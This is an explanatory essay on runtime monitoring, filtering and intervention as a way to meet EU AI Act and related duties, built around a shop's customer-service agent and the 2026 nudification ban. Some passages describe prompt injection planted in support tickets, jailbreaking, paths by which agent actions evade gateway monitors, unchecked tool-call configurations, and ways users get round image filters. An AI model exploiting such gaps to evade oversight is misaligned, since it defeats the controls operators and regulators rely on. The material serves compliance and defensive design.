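# Runtime monitoring and control of AI outputs as a means of meeting regulatory requirements

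## What monitoring, filtering and intervention are

A runtime control is any mechanism that acts on an AI system's inputs, outputs or actions while people are using the system, even if it only records them. Examples include a filter that keeps a chatbot from printing a stranger's phone number and a gate that holds back a large refund until an employee approves it. Some legal duties concern what a system does to a particular person on a particular occasion, and checking the system's behaviour as it happens is one way to meet them. The three forms of runtime control are monitoring, filtering and intervention.

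### One request through a shop's agent

An online shop might put an AI agent on its customer-service page. An agent here is a language model that can call software functions, known as tools. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building AI agents* separates data tools, which fetch records, from action tools, which send messages or change records. The shop's agent could use both kinds to look up a customer's account, issue a refund and send a marketing email. *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (Kahani, Barati and Addae, 2026) uses a very similar agent as a test case, applying a set of data-protection rules to a personal-shopper demo from one of OpenAI's developer kits.

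Under the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, a model needs further components, such as a user interface, before it counts as an AI system. The European Commission says that an agent will typically count as a system because it usually has an interface. The shop's system consists of the model, its tools, its standing instructions, the chat window and any checks around them. Most runtime controls are in the software around the model.

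The European Commission's *Article 3* page also defines two roles under the Act. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. If a software firm sells the agent to the shop, the firm is the provider and the shop is the deployer. If the shop builds the agent on someone else's model and runs it under its own brand, the shop is both. The roles matter in practice because the company that hosts the model can read its inputs and outputs but cannot see the shop's consent records unless the shop sends them.

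A customer writes to a shop that their kettle arrived broken and asks for a refund. They also say they signed up for the shop's offers the day before, and ask for the new discounts by email. The shop has no record of the sign-up.

The message first goes through an input check, usually a classifier, which is a model that assigns content to a category such as permitted or forbidden. Microsoft's Foundry platform runs classifiers at up to four points: the user's input, the tool call, the tool's response and the final output. A check on the input can stop the whole request before anything happens, but it is based only on the customer's words, not on what the model will do with them. *Guardrails and human review*, OpenAI's guide for developers, describes two ways to run this check. It can finish before the main model starts, or the two can run in parallel, which saves time but may waste work. Either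 way, our customer's message would pass because it asks for nothing forbidden.

The model then reads the message along with its instructions and the conversation so far. At this stage, a control outside the model can observe little except any reasoning the model writes out. The model then proposes looking up the account, refunding the kettle and sending the discounts, but none of these actions has been carried out yet.

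The tool call is therefore the most useful place to put a check. A check there can read the tool's name and the exact details (which account, what amount, which address) and compare them with the shop's own records. It lets the lookup through and can hold a large refund for a person to review. In OpenAI's kit, the run records an interruption instead of executing the tool, saves its state, and resumes from the same place once someone approves or rejects the action, even if that takes a while. In the system that Kahani and colleagues built, only the shop's own opt-in mechanism can create a record of consent, so the customer's claim to have signed up doesn't count and the control blocks the marketing email.

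A classifier that read only the email would have found nothing wrong with it. The email is a friendly message about kettles, and it is unlawful because something that should have happened earlier did not. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) gives a similar example, in which a database read followed by an email to an outsider may be a data leak even though either step can be innocent alone. To catch such cases, a control needs the event trace, which is the ordered record of messages, tool calls and other steps in one run of the system.

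When the lookup tool returns the customer's record, a further check can inspect it. The record may hold more personal data than a refund requires. It may also hold instructions that an attacker planted in an old support ticket, hoping the model would follow them. The check can remove either before the model reads the record.

The output check runs last, on the full reply, before the customer sees any of it. It can remove another customer's address or withhold the reply. It can't reverse the refund, because the payment has already gone through.

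Meanwhile the system writes a log, a stored record of what happened. A log can capture every step, but it doesn't stop any of them. Kahani and colleagues keep two logs. One holds only the events that the control let through, and the agent continues from that log. The other holds everything, including blocked calls and the reason for each block, for a compliance reviewer to read.

The human reviewer works from such records, often after the conversation has ended. Microsoft has a process like this for the OpenAI models it hosts. Authorised employees look at flagged prompts and replies and confirm or correct the classification. Once they have confirmed enough abuse, Microsoft emails the customer responsible. The shop's reviewer could freeze an account or switch off the marketing tool, but couldn't recall an email already sent.

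All of this assumes that the agent's actions pass through the checkpoints, and some may not. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) lists fifteen paths by which an agent's action can reach the outside world and eight arrangements of controls. A gateway placed in front of the agent checks only the tool calls that travel through it. Code that the agent runs can open a network connection directly, or start a background process that keeps running after the check ends. By the paper's analysis, five of the fifteen paths escape every arrangement except one that monitors from the kernel, the core of the operating system. But a kernel monitor would record only that the shop's server had contacted a mail server, not whether the message was marketing. The paper's test workload exercised only four of the fifteen paths, so its findings for the other eleven come from analysis. Still, it hardly takes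 an experiment to show that some actions can bypass a gateway.

Configuration can also leave gaps. On Microsoft's platform, an agent's own settings fully replace those of the underlying model, so a developer who sets up checks on input and output but forgets the tool calls leaves those calls unchecked. In OpenAI's toolkit, input checks run only for the first agent in a chain, and output checks run only for the agent that writes the final answer. OpenAI advises developers to put validation next to the tool that has the side effect.

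### The three terms and the decisions behind them

Monitoring is observing and recording what a system does without changing it. Filtering is automatically passing, altering or blocking a single input, output or action. Intervention is a response that affects more than a single input, output or action, such as handing the case to a person, suspending an account or stopping the system.

Microsoft's settings show how thin the line between monitoring and filtering can be. A control set to "annotate" attaches the classifier's finding to the content and lets it through. Set to "annotate and block", the same classifier with the same finding stops it. (For agents, Microsoft offers only the second.)

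| Decision | In the shop | Form of control |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | The account lookup runs as proposed | Filtering |
| Redact | The reply goes out without another customer's address | Filtering |
| Block | The marketing email never leaves | Filtering |
| Escalate | A €900 refund waits for an employee | Intervention |
| Suspend | The shop freezes an account after its tenth refund claim in a day | Intervention |

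Some designs can send a proposal back with a correction instead of passing or blocking it. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) describes a check on tool calls that returns feedback and lets the agent try again. If the agent uses up its retries without fixing the problem, the check moves from filtering to intervention by permanently blocking the call and alerting a person, who receives the full history of the interaction and the feedback.

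Usage in the field is looser than these definitions. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards institute NIST, counts any type of measurement as monitoring. Kahani and colleagues call their control a monitor although it blocks things, while Kaptein and colleagues classify blocking as intervention. The narrower senses are worth keeping because a shop that only monitors learns about the unlawful email after the customer has received it.

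Kaptein and colleagues point out that a company using someone else's agent service may get logs but no way to intervene before an action runs. The company can then find and report breaches but can't prevent them.

Controls can also break, so someone has to decide in advance what happens when they do. A control that fails closed blocks the output when it is broken or its result is uncertain, while one that fails open lets the output through. By default, OpenAI's Guardrails software continues as if a broken check had found nothing, a setting it labels "fail-safe mode", and developers must switch on a strict mode to get an error instead. Kaptein and colleagues, two of whom work at a company that builds such controls, consider failing closed the only acceptable default where regulation requires the guarantee. For the shop, this could mean that a crashed consent check stops all marketing email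 until someone repairs it.

A control also differs from a policy document. The sentence "no marketing without consent" in the shop's handbook is a policy. The control is the software that holds the email while it looks for a record of consent. Pasting the sentence into the model's instructions doesn't make it a control either. Kaptein and colleagues argue that instructions make a forbidden action less likely, but nothing stops the action if the model still proposes it. *Who judges the judges?* (2026) argues that under existing frameworks companies declare compliance at deployment and never check it again against real behaviour. That is too sweeping, since Kaptein and colleagues had already described a working runtime system, but it does identify the confusion between having a rule and enforcing it.

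### What runtime control is not

Training a model to refuse is one of four other practices that aim at some of the same problems. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, which *AI Act Documents* reproduces, lists "monitoring and filtering" of inputs and outputs as one kind of safety measure and fine-tuning a model to refuse certain requests as another. Unlike training, a runtime control acts on the model's inputs and outputs without changing the model itself. *AgentTrust* (2026), which presents an external checker for agents' tool use, treats the two as complementary, with the checker meant to catch mistakes that a trained model still makes.

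Testing before release examines a sample of behaviour, mostly in a controlled setting, and does not affect real customers' requests. A periodic audit checks whether the controls worked over a past period, often using logs from monitoring. The boundary between monitoring and auditing is unsettled, and NIST's *New Report*, which announces the institute's study, lists the relation between them as an open question. Aggregate performance tracking measures totals and averages, such as the share of refund requests that the agent handles correctly.

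Two cases are borderline. In the first, the model itself replies that it can't send offers until the customer opts in. The result for the customer is the same as if a control had blocked the email, but Kahani and colleagues label the two outcomes differently in their tests. They use "blocked" when the control stopped the event and "model-refused" when the agent declined before reaching a tool. They are right to separate the two, because a refusal is an output of the model, and the model's outputs are among the things a control exists to check. When the model refuses, the check on the email tool never runs, so the shop can't learn from refusals whether that check works.

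The other case is a weekly drift report. Drift is a gradual change in how a system behaves after release. Suppose the report shows that the agent granted 71% of refund requests this week, up from 62% a month ago. Monitoring supplied the data, and in NIST's broad sense the report is monitoring too. But it gives only overall rates and doesn't act on any particular input, output or action, so it belongs with aggregate tracking. It becomes part of a runtime control once the shop ties a response to it, for instance by suspending the refund tool whenever the rate passes 70%. One reason to do this is that, as Kaptein and colleagues concede, checks on individual steps can miss drift when each step on its own stays under their threshold.

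### The argument in five premises

The case that compliance with some AI rules depends on runtime control has five premises.

1. Some legal duties attach to how an AI system behaves in use.
2. Testing before release cannot settle how the system will behave in use.
3. A control can recognise a breach from the information that reaches it.
4. The control can do so accurately, and in time to prevent or correct the breach.
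5. The company can show that the control works.

If all five premises hold for a given duty, a company needs a runtime control to meet that duty and can meet it with one. Premises 1 and 2 establish the need, and premises 3 to 5 establish that a control can meet it. If any of premises 3 to 5 fails while the first two hold, the company has a duty that no available control lets it meet. Premises 3 to 5 can also hold for one duty and fail for another in the same system. In the shop example, a check can look up recorded consent in a database, but no database entry shows whether a reply about refund rights would mislead an anxious customer.

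The premises don't cover whether compliance achieves the rule's purpose. The shop could block every marketing email that lacks recorded consent, prove this to an auditor, and still send customers as many unwanted emails as before, because it collects consent through a checkout box that hardly anyone reads.

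## Legal duties that depend on how a system behaves in use

The rule against sending marketing without consent applies to each email, so the shop breaks it when the agent emails someone who hasn't consented, however carefully anyone tested the agent beforehand. Most duties in the EU AI Act instead require a company to design a system in a certain way, keep records, watch for problems or report them, and a company can meet several of these duties without ever stopping an output. The first premise, that legal duties depend on how a system behaves in use, is therefore true of less of the Act than one might expect of a law about AI.

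### Four kinds of duty

A duty of result requires that an output never occurs, or that it carries a mark. The AI Act's main examples are in Article 50, which requires a provider whose system generates text, images, audio or video to make sure that software can detect the output as artificial. The consent rule for marketing is also a duty of result, but it comes from privacy law, which the Act leaves in place. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an online copy by the non-profit Future of Life Institute of the regulation that amended the Act in July 2026, includes a reworded clause preserving privacy law.

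A duty to have safeguards requires protective measures of a certain quality, but one bad output does not by itself breach it. Under Article 15 of the EU AI Act, a high-risk system must be "as resilient as possible" to errors. The Act gives no figure for this, whereas China's standard for chatbots sets refusal rates. The EU's new ban on AI systems that produce non-consensual intimate images also depends on safeguards, at least for providers who never intended that use.

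A duty of process requires an activity, such as managing risks or keeping logs. A company that skips the activity is in breach even if its system never harms anyone. A duty to report arises only once something has gone wrong, and usually has a deadline.

Suppose the shop also buys a system that ranks job applicants. Recruitment, unlike handling refunds, is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so the software firm is now the provider of a high-risk system and the shop is its deployer. One week the tool ranks every applicant over fifty at the bottom. That outcome may itself break employment discrimination law. An authority enforcing the AI Act would instead mostly ask whether the firm had managed the risk, whether the system kept logs, whether someone at the shop could overrule the ranking, and whether anyone reported what happened.

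### The timetable after the 2026 amendments

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, a date several papers from 2026 still give, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed them a few days beforehand. For the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, they now start on 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028. The recitals of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) give late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities as the reasons for the delay.

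| Article | Who owes the duty | Kind | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9, risk management | Provider of a high-risk system | Process | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| 12, logging | Provider of a high-risk system | Process | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| 14, human oversight | Provider of a high-risk system | Process | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| 15, accuracy and robustness | Provider of a high-risk system | Safeguards | December 2027 or August 2028 |
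| 26, use and monitoring | Deployer of a high-risk system | Process and reporting | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| 50, marks and notices | Providers and deployers, at any risk level | Result | 2 August 2026; marking by older systems, 2 December 2026 |
| 55, systemic risk | Provider of a most advanced model | Safeguards and reporting | 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| 72, post-market monitoring | Provider of a high-risk system | Process | In effect, December 2027 or August 2028 |
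| 73, serious incidents | Provider of a high-risk system | Reporting | In effect, December 2027 or August 2028 |

The dates for Articles 72 and 73 are an inference. The postponement covers Chapter III of the Act, and these articles are in Chapter IX. But they apply only to high-risk systems, and the rules that classify a system as high-risk are in Chapter III, so the articles seem to have nothing to apply to until December 2027.

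The high-risk rules will apply to systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly after the starting date, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The law firm Cooley reads the exemption as covering a whole type and model, so that a provider could keep selling units of an unchanged product. A design change is an odd trigger for a law that is partly about behaviour in use. The ranking tool's results could drift a long way as the pool of applicants changes, but the tool would stay outside the rules as long as nobody altered its design.

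Enforcement has already begun for the most advanced models. Their providers had a year to comply before the European Commission gained enforcement powers over them on 2 August 2026. The AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, alone supervises most systems whose provider also built the underlying model. It can order a company to keep all the data and documents needed to assess compliance. The shop's agent runs on another company's model, so a national authority supervises it instead.

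### What the high-risk articles require during use

*Article 9*, in the European Commission's online edition of the amended Act, contains the broadest of the high-risk duties. Providers must manage risks continuously over the system's whole life, using data from monitoring after release. The duty covers only risks that they can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. They must remove what they can by design and then, "where appropriate", add control measures for the remaining risks. An output filter could be one of those measures.

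Providers must also test before release, against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they set beforehand, and the remaining risk must be acceptable. Article 9 is concerned with rates of failure, so a firm whose ranking tool makes a bad error once in ten thousand applications has not necessarily broken it.

*Article 15* comes closer to requiring a check on inputs. High-risk systems must perform consistently throughout their lives and resist attempts by outsiders to alter their outputs. Where appropriate, the provider's technical solutions must include measures to "prevent, detect, respond to" attacks, including inputs designed to make the model err. Such inputs can be detected only once they arrive. But "where appropriate" leaves the provider a choice, and it might argue that it has trained the model to withstand the attacks it expects.

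Logging is different, because the law requires it outright. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 12* page, a high-risk system must be technically able to record events automatically over its lifetime. This is a legal requirement for a runtime control, though one that only records. The events must be relevant to spotting risks and substantial changes, to the provider's monitoring after release and to the deployer's own monitoring. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera against a database, the Act lists minimum contents:

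- the start and end of each use
- the database searched
- the input that produced a match
- the people who verified the result

For a ranking tool it has no such list, and the provider must work out which events matter.

*Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The person in charge must be able to disregard or reverse an output and to halt the system safely, for example with a stop button. These requirements cover what the person is able to do, not how well they do it. For remote biometric identification, the article also bars a deployer from acting on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. This blocks a single action until it has been checked, much like the shop's hold on large refunds, and is the nearest the high-risk rules come to requiring that a specific act never happen unchecked.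 The two-person check need not apply to police, migration, border and asylum uses where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. This exception covers some of the uses where a false match would do the most damage.

Deployers have their own duties under *Article 26*. The shop would have to monitor the ranking tool in line with the provider's instructions and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. If it had reason to think that the tool presented a risk even when used as instructed, it would have to inform the provider and the authority and suspend use. Monitoring does not always require a new system, since a bank meets the monitoring duty for its credit-scoring system by following the internal governance rules of financial services law.

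*Article 72* also requires providers to "actively and systematically" collect and analyse data on how their systems perform throughout their lifetime, so that they can evaluate whether the systems continue to comply. Deployers may supply the data, and the article does not require the provider to see each output as it happens. A report like the weekly one on refund drift, which was too coarse to count as a runtime control, could help a high-risk provider meet this duty. Providers will know more once the Commission publishes its guidance and template, which are due by 2 September 2027, three months before the first high-risk duties start.

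Article 73 sets the deadlines for reporting serious incidents to the authorities. The general limit is 15 days, but it is 10 days for a death and two for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) lists early detection of risks among the aims of this duty. However, the outer time limits run from the day the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident. Taken alone, Article 73 would therefore favour companies that do not monitor their systems. Articles 26 and 72 remove much of that advantage, because a company that fails to monitor breaches those articles instead.

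### Marks and notices under Article 50

Article 50 already applies, and it covers the shop's customer-service agent as well as high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* sets out each party's duties. Providers of generative systems must add machine-readable marks to their outputs so that software can detect that the outputs are artificial. Systems on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December 2026 to comply. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

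The marking duty does not cover source code, short strings of numbers or letters, output that only other machines will process, or help with standard editing. It applies to all other output, though how good the mark must be depends on the type of content, the cost and the state of the art. A provider can meet the duty by having the software attach a mark to everything the model generates. This is a simple runtime control because it never has to assess whether a particular text is lawful.

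The duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI is usually similar. The notice must be there from the start of the first interaction, unless a reasonably well-informed and observant person would find it obvious that they are dealing with an AI. A fixed line of text at the top of the shop's chat window would meet this duty.

Disclosure is harder for agents that contact people on their own. The Commission's guidelines, as summarised in Orrick's *Transparency Obligations for AI-Generated Content (Article 50)* (2026), require providers to design agents that disclose that they are artificial and whom they act for. Agents must do this at every new interaction and at key steps such as authorisation, even where contact with a human is only likely. If the shop's agent, while handling the broken kettle, writes to an employee of the delivery company who has never seen the chat window, the provider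 must either have put the notice in every message the agent sends or have a way to detect that this message starts an exchange with a new person.

Deployers have labelling duties too, and these depend more on content. They must visibly label deepfakes, meaning artificial images, audio or video that would falsely appear authentic, and can't rely on the provider's invisible mark. They must also label AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed its substance, not just its spelling, or exercised editorial control over it. If the shop published AI-written articles, a warning about kettle safety might need a label, but a recipe would not. Unless the shop labelled everything, its software would have to tell these two kinds of article apart and have a record of whether an editor had reviewed each one.

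### The most advanced models and the code of practice

Article 55 applies to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, roughly the most capable models, which could cause large-scale harm. The text on the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* page requires these providers to evaluate their models, including by adversarial testing, to assess and mitigate systemic risks, to track and report serious incidents, and to protect the model against theft and attack. It does not specify how providers should mitigate the risks.

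The safety chapter of the EU's code of practice, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, requires signatories to adopt safety mitigations that are "appropriate", which includes being "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure". The chapter lists jailbreaking, in which a user words a request to get around the model's restrictions, as one such pressure. Monitoring and filtering is one of its eight examples of mitigations. Others include refusal training, cleaning the training data and limiting access to vetted users. A signatory could therefore leave out filtering if its other mitigations were robust enough. It would have to defend that choice, because each signatory must send the AI Office a report describing all its safety mitigations, how they meet the standard and where they fall short.

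Signatories have less choice about monitoring after release. They must do it in some appropriate form, and those that run products on their own model must monitor the model inside those products. The methods listed are again examples, ranging from user feedback and rewards for finding flaws to privacy-preserving logs of inputs and outputs. A provider could meet much of this requirement without reading any conversations.

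The code's incident rules require signatories to send a first report within two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harms. A final report is due within 60 days of resolving the incident and must include a root cause analysis covering the outputs that led to the harm, the inputs behind them, and any safeguard that failed or was bypassed. A provider that kept no records could still file a report but could hardly explain what had happened. One of the code's recitals adds that such information "may be lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time the provider hears of the incident. This is the most direct argument in any of these texts for recording behaviour in use.

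The code is voluntary, but the Commission and the board of national AI regulators consider it an adequate way to show compliance, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Providers that sign and adhere to it have less paperwork and more certainty. Under Article 55, providers may rely on the code only until a harmonised European standard exists. Only providers that follow such a standard get the stronger benefit of a presumption of conformity. A provider that follows neither the code nor a standard must show the Commission another adequate means of compliance. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed the code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it must prove compliance on transparency and copyright in other ways. Meta is not on the list of signatories, but the same Article 55 duties apply to any of its models that meet the definition.

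A separate voluntary code covers marking and labelling under Article 50 and has much the same effect. The Commission warns that companies that do not join the code may receive more requests for information.

### California and New York

Two US state laws partly overlap with Article 55. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both require the largest developers to publish a safety framework and to report serious safety incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. California shortens its limit to 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Neither law requires developers to filter outputs, but SB 53 penalises a developer that fails to follow its own published framework, so a developer that commits to filtering in its framework is then legally required to do it. California's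 SB 243, which covers companion chatbots, is closer to regulating what happens in a conversation.

A December 2025 executive order directed the US Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order cannot itself override a state statute, because that requires an act of Congress or a court ruling.

### Whether design and testing are enough

A provider's lawyer could read all nine articles of the AI Act and conclude that the company needs no filter, because none of them mentions one and the code lists filtering only as an option. Articles 12 and 14 describe a log and a stop button, which engineers can build and check before release. Article 9 accepts testing against thresholds and allows some remaining risk. On this reading, the provider complies through design, testing and documents, and treats whatever the system later does to an individual applicant as data for the next review.

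The lawyer is right about much of this, but the argument relies too heavily on tests to show how the system will behave. A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so the same request can get a lawful reply one time and an unlawful one the next. Suppose testers run the shop's agent 1,000 times and see no breach. If p is the chance of a breach in each conversation, the chance of a clean test is (1 − p)^1000. That is still 5% when p is about 0.003, so at the usual 95% confidence level, a clean test cannot rule out a breach rate of about 0.3%. At 100,000 conversations a month, that would be about 300 breaches. More clean tests would lower the rate that cannot be ruled out, but never to zero.

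The calculation also assumes that test conversations resemble real ones. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains why they may not. A model can behave as expected on test data from the original population and then change its output when someone alters the input slightly. The change can be unintentional. For example, a hospital that buys a new X-ray machine may change the format of the images its model receives. A model's own outputs can also change the data that reaches it later. Applicants who learn which phrases the ranking tool favours will rewrite their CVs, and the tool will then rank documents unlike those in its tests.

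Parts of the Act reflect the same view. Article 72 would have little purpose if a test before release settled compliance for good, and Article 14 is aimed in particular at risks that remain after a provider has met the other requirements. The second premise, that testing before release cannot establish how a system will behave, is therefore sound as a general claim. But it does not follow that every duty in the Act needs a control to catch what testing missed.

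Variation matters most where a duty depends on the content or circumstances of each output, as with the shop's consent rule, an agent that must recognise a new person, or a publisher that labels only some of its texts. Both premises hold for these duties, except that a company can often meet a duty by design if it is willing to give up the feature. For example, the shop could remove its agent's email tool, and would then need no test to show that the agent sends no unlawful marketing through it.

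Unpredictable wording doesn't affect the machine-readable mark or the notice in the chat window, because software can add them whatever the model writes. Engineers can check that step before release and expect it to keep working. High-risk systems will also need the log and the stop button under Articles 12 and 14, even if the model behaves identically every time.

Articles 15 and 55 give a provider good reason to keep some control in place during use, because attackers keep inventing new inputs after release, but they don't specify which control. A provider that relied on refusal training and restricted access could comply if the result was robust enough, though neither article defines how robust that is.

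A provider can meet the reporting duties only if it learns of the incident. If the ranking tool's treatment of older applicants amounted to a serious incident, the provider would breach Article 73 by missing the reporting deadline, not by lacking a filter, although a filter that blocked the ranking would have left nothing to report. The provider could learn of the incident from a monitoring system or from a rejected applicant's complaint, but the applicant may never find out how the tool ranked anyone else.

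## When the adequacy of a safeguard decides whether a product is legal

Since 2 December 2026, a company can break the AI Act by offering an image generator whose safeguards are too weak. A ban that took effect that day adds two practices to Article 5, the Act's list of forbidden uses of AI, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). One is making realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. The other is making child sexual abuse material, regardless of consent.

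As news reports say, the law bans "nudification" apps, which turn an ordinary photo of someone into a fake nude. It also covers general image generators that nobody built for that use. Whether such a generator is legal depends on whether its safeguards are good enough. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, more than double the maximum for leaving out the marks that Article 50 requires.

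For most duties, the accuracy of a control and the evidence that it works (the fourth and fifth premises) affect whether a company manages to comply, but they aren't written into the law. Under this ban, they are close to being the legal test.

### What providers and deployers may not do

The rule on intimate material covers only realistic depictions. According to the recitals, the introductory text that helps courts interpret the articles, the person's face, voice or body must be believable, even if the scene around them is not. Cartoons fall outside the ban, as do nudes that show no identifiable person. A tool may change the background or contrast of an existing nude photo, but it may not expose more of the body without that person's consent.

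A provider breaks the ban if it offers a system intended to make the forbidden material, or a system with some other purpose that foreseeably and repeatedly produces such material and lacks adequate safeguards. The maker of a nudification app therefore gains little by adding a filter for the worst requests, because the app's purpose already makes it illegal.

By contrast, the provider of an app that makes nude images of consenting adults needs to reliably collect the consent of the person in the picture and be able to demonstrate it later. This resembles the shop's check for a recorded opt-in before it sends marketing, but is harder because the customer who uploads a photo may not be the person in it.

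The rule for deployers is narrower. They break the ban only if they use a system for the purpose of making the forbidden material. Suppose our shop starts selling clothes and adds a virtual fitting room, where customers upload a photo and see themselves in the clothes. The recitals mention try-on tools as lawful so long as they don't expose intimate parts without consent. One customer uploads a photo of a colleague, asks for a transparent swimsuit and gets a fake nude. The shop didn't use the tool for that purpose, so as a deployer it has not broken the ban, even if the tool had no safeguards. The software firm that supplied the tool may well have. If the shop built the fitting room itself on another company's model, it is also the provider and is responsible for the safeguards.

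The ban probably does not cover the customer, because the AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use. Criminal law may still apply to what the customer did. The Act instead puts the burden on whoever can change the system. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) quotes Michael McNamara, who helped lead the European Parliament's work on the law, describing the aim as "stopping it at source".

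### The wording of the test

The ban applies to a system with another purpose only if three conditions are all met. The forbidden output must be a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of how the system is built or of its features. Users must be able to get that output without significant technical modification. The system must also lack "reasonable and adequate" safeguards that reliably prevent the output and correct observed or reported misuse.

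The provider of a photo editor can rarely argue that misuse was unforeseeable. If a tool accepts pictures of people and can draw bare skin, somebody will try to make nude images of the people pictured. The provider must also expect users to work around its safeguards, since the recitals list "reasonably foreseeable circumvention" among the things it has to consider. A filter that blocks the word "naked" but none of its synonyms would be inadequate for this reason.

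Under the recitals, what is "reasonable" depends on the specific system and how the provider releases it. A tool that edits photos of real people will need stronger protection than one that draws floor plans. The recitals don't mention the provider's budget.

To be "adequate", the safeguards must match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of the forbidden output. A provider therefore can't defend a poor filter by pointing out that its competitors' filters are equally poor. It also can't rely on having bought the best filter available without evidence of how well that filter works in its own product.

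This evidence is difficult to produce for child sexual abuse material, because testers have to try to make the system generate illegal material to find out whether a safeguard works. Under the recitals, the ban should not stop legitimate testing where national law provides a "without right" defence, meaning a legal excuse for handling such material. Whether a provider can safely run the tests may therefore depend on the country. A provider in a country with no clear defence would have to show that its safeguard works without directly testing whether it blocks the material.

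The hardest phrase to interpret is "reliably prevent". The better reading is that failures must be rare and that users must not be able to produce them at will, though neither the article nor the recitals give a figure for how rare. If "reliably" meant "always", no general image generator could comply, and the words "reasonable and adequate" would add nothing. The recitals also justify the ban's effect on free expression partly on the ground that providers who never intended the harm need only take reasonable and adequate measures. A strict regulator could still insist on prevention, because the article uses "reliably prevent" without qualification. Under the recitals, safeguards that "sufficiently reduce" the likelihood are also acceptable, but recitals can't override an article.

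The last element is correction, which requires a provider to be able to fix misuse that it has seen or that others have reported, including new ways around its safeguards. The article sets no deadline for this. It also leaves a provider some incentive not to look for misuse, since misuse that nobody observes or reports needs no correction. The incentive is limited, because the provider must still prevent foreseeable misuse, and a regulator could ask how it knows its safeguards work if it never checks.

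### The measures in recital 12

Recital 12 gives examples of suitable safeguards. Several are runtime controls in the sense used here, but some act on the model before release.

| Measure | Runtime control? | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Data cleaning | No | The provider removes harmful material before training |
| Refusal training | No | The provider trains the model to decline |
| Safe prompt design | Not by itself | Standing instructions make the output less likely but can't stop it |
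| Output controls | Yes, filtering | Software checks or alters an image before the user gets it |
| Runtime prompt guardrails | Yes, filtering | Software checks the request before or while the model works |
| Content classification and filtering | Yes, filtering | A classifier sorts content, and the system blocks what is forbidden |
| Usage restrictions | Sometimes | An enforced limit on accounts or features is a control, but a line in the terms of service is not |
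| Abuse detection | Yes, monitoring | Software looks for patterns such as repeated blocked requests |
| Notice and action | Yes, once someone acts on a notice | Victims or users report misuse, and the provider responds |

None of these measures is compulsory, so a provider could in principle rely on data cleaning and refusal training if they worked well enough. This would be difficult for a company that hosts its own generator, because it must correct misuse after release, and retraining a model is usually slower than changing a filter. The company must also keep up with the state of the art. If most comparable services check each image before delivering it, a provider that doesn't will have to explain why its approach is as good.

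The recitals also suggest that providers with effective control over a system, for instance through a website, could follow and report cases of misuse while complying with privacy law. The ban gives the provider of a hosted generator strong reasons to have a runtime control, though it never states that one is needed.

### Four hard cases

If a hosted service's filter stops 99% of attempts and users make 200,000 attempts in a month, 2,000 succeed. Whether the service is legal also depends a good deal on what happens after a blocked attempt. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of getting through, a user who can keep trying has about an even chance of at least one success in 69 attempts. A usage restriction that suspends the account after five attempts lowers that chance to about 5%.

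Assuming that failures are independent is also generous. Most of the 1% that gets through may come from a single phrasing that works nearly every time, which users will share with one another. That would clearly be a reproducible outcome, and the provider would have to close the gap once it learned of it. A filter that stops 98% of attempts but has no such gap might be easier to defend. The state of the art also matters, so 99% would look poor if comparable services stopped 99.9%.

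When users can delete a downloadable model's filter, the central question is whether deleting it counts as a "significant technical modification". It probably doesn't if the filter is a separate file or a setting that anyone can switch off. In that case, the provider can't rely on the filter and needs protection inside the model, through data cleaning or refusal training. Skilled users can also undo refusal training by training the model further, but it is easier to argue that this is a significant modification.

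Correction is also harder, because the provider can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. The recitals allow for this by making the duty to correct depend on the release strategy, and they specifically mention open-source releases. The provider could still fix the next version and stop distributing the old one. Uncomfortably, this reduces a company's duty to correct when the company has given up the means of doing so. It would be sensible to expect more prevention before such a release, and the word "reasonable" allows for that.

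A developer that publishes only the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, might argue that it has not released an AI system, since a model needs further components to become one. On that view, the first company to build an app with the weights would be the provider. The argument has some merit, though the recital on open-source releases suggests that lawmakers expected the ban to cover at least some of them.

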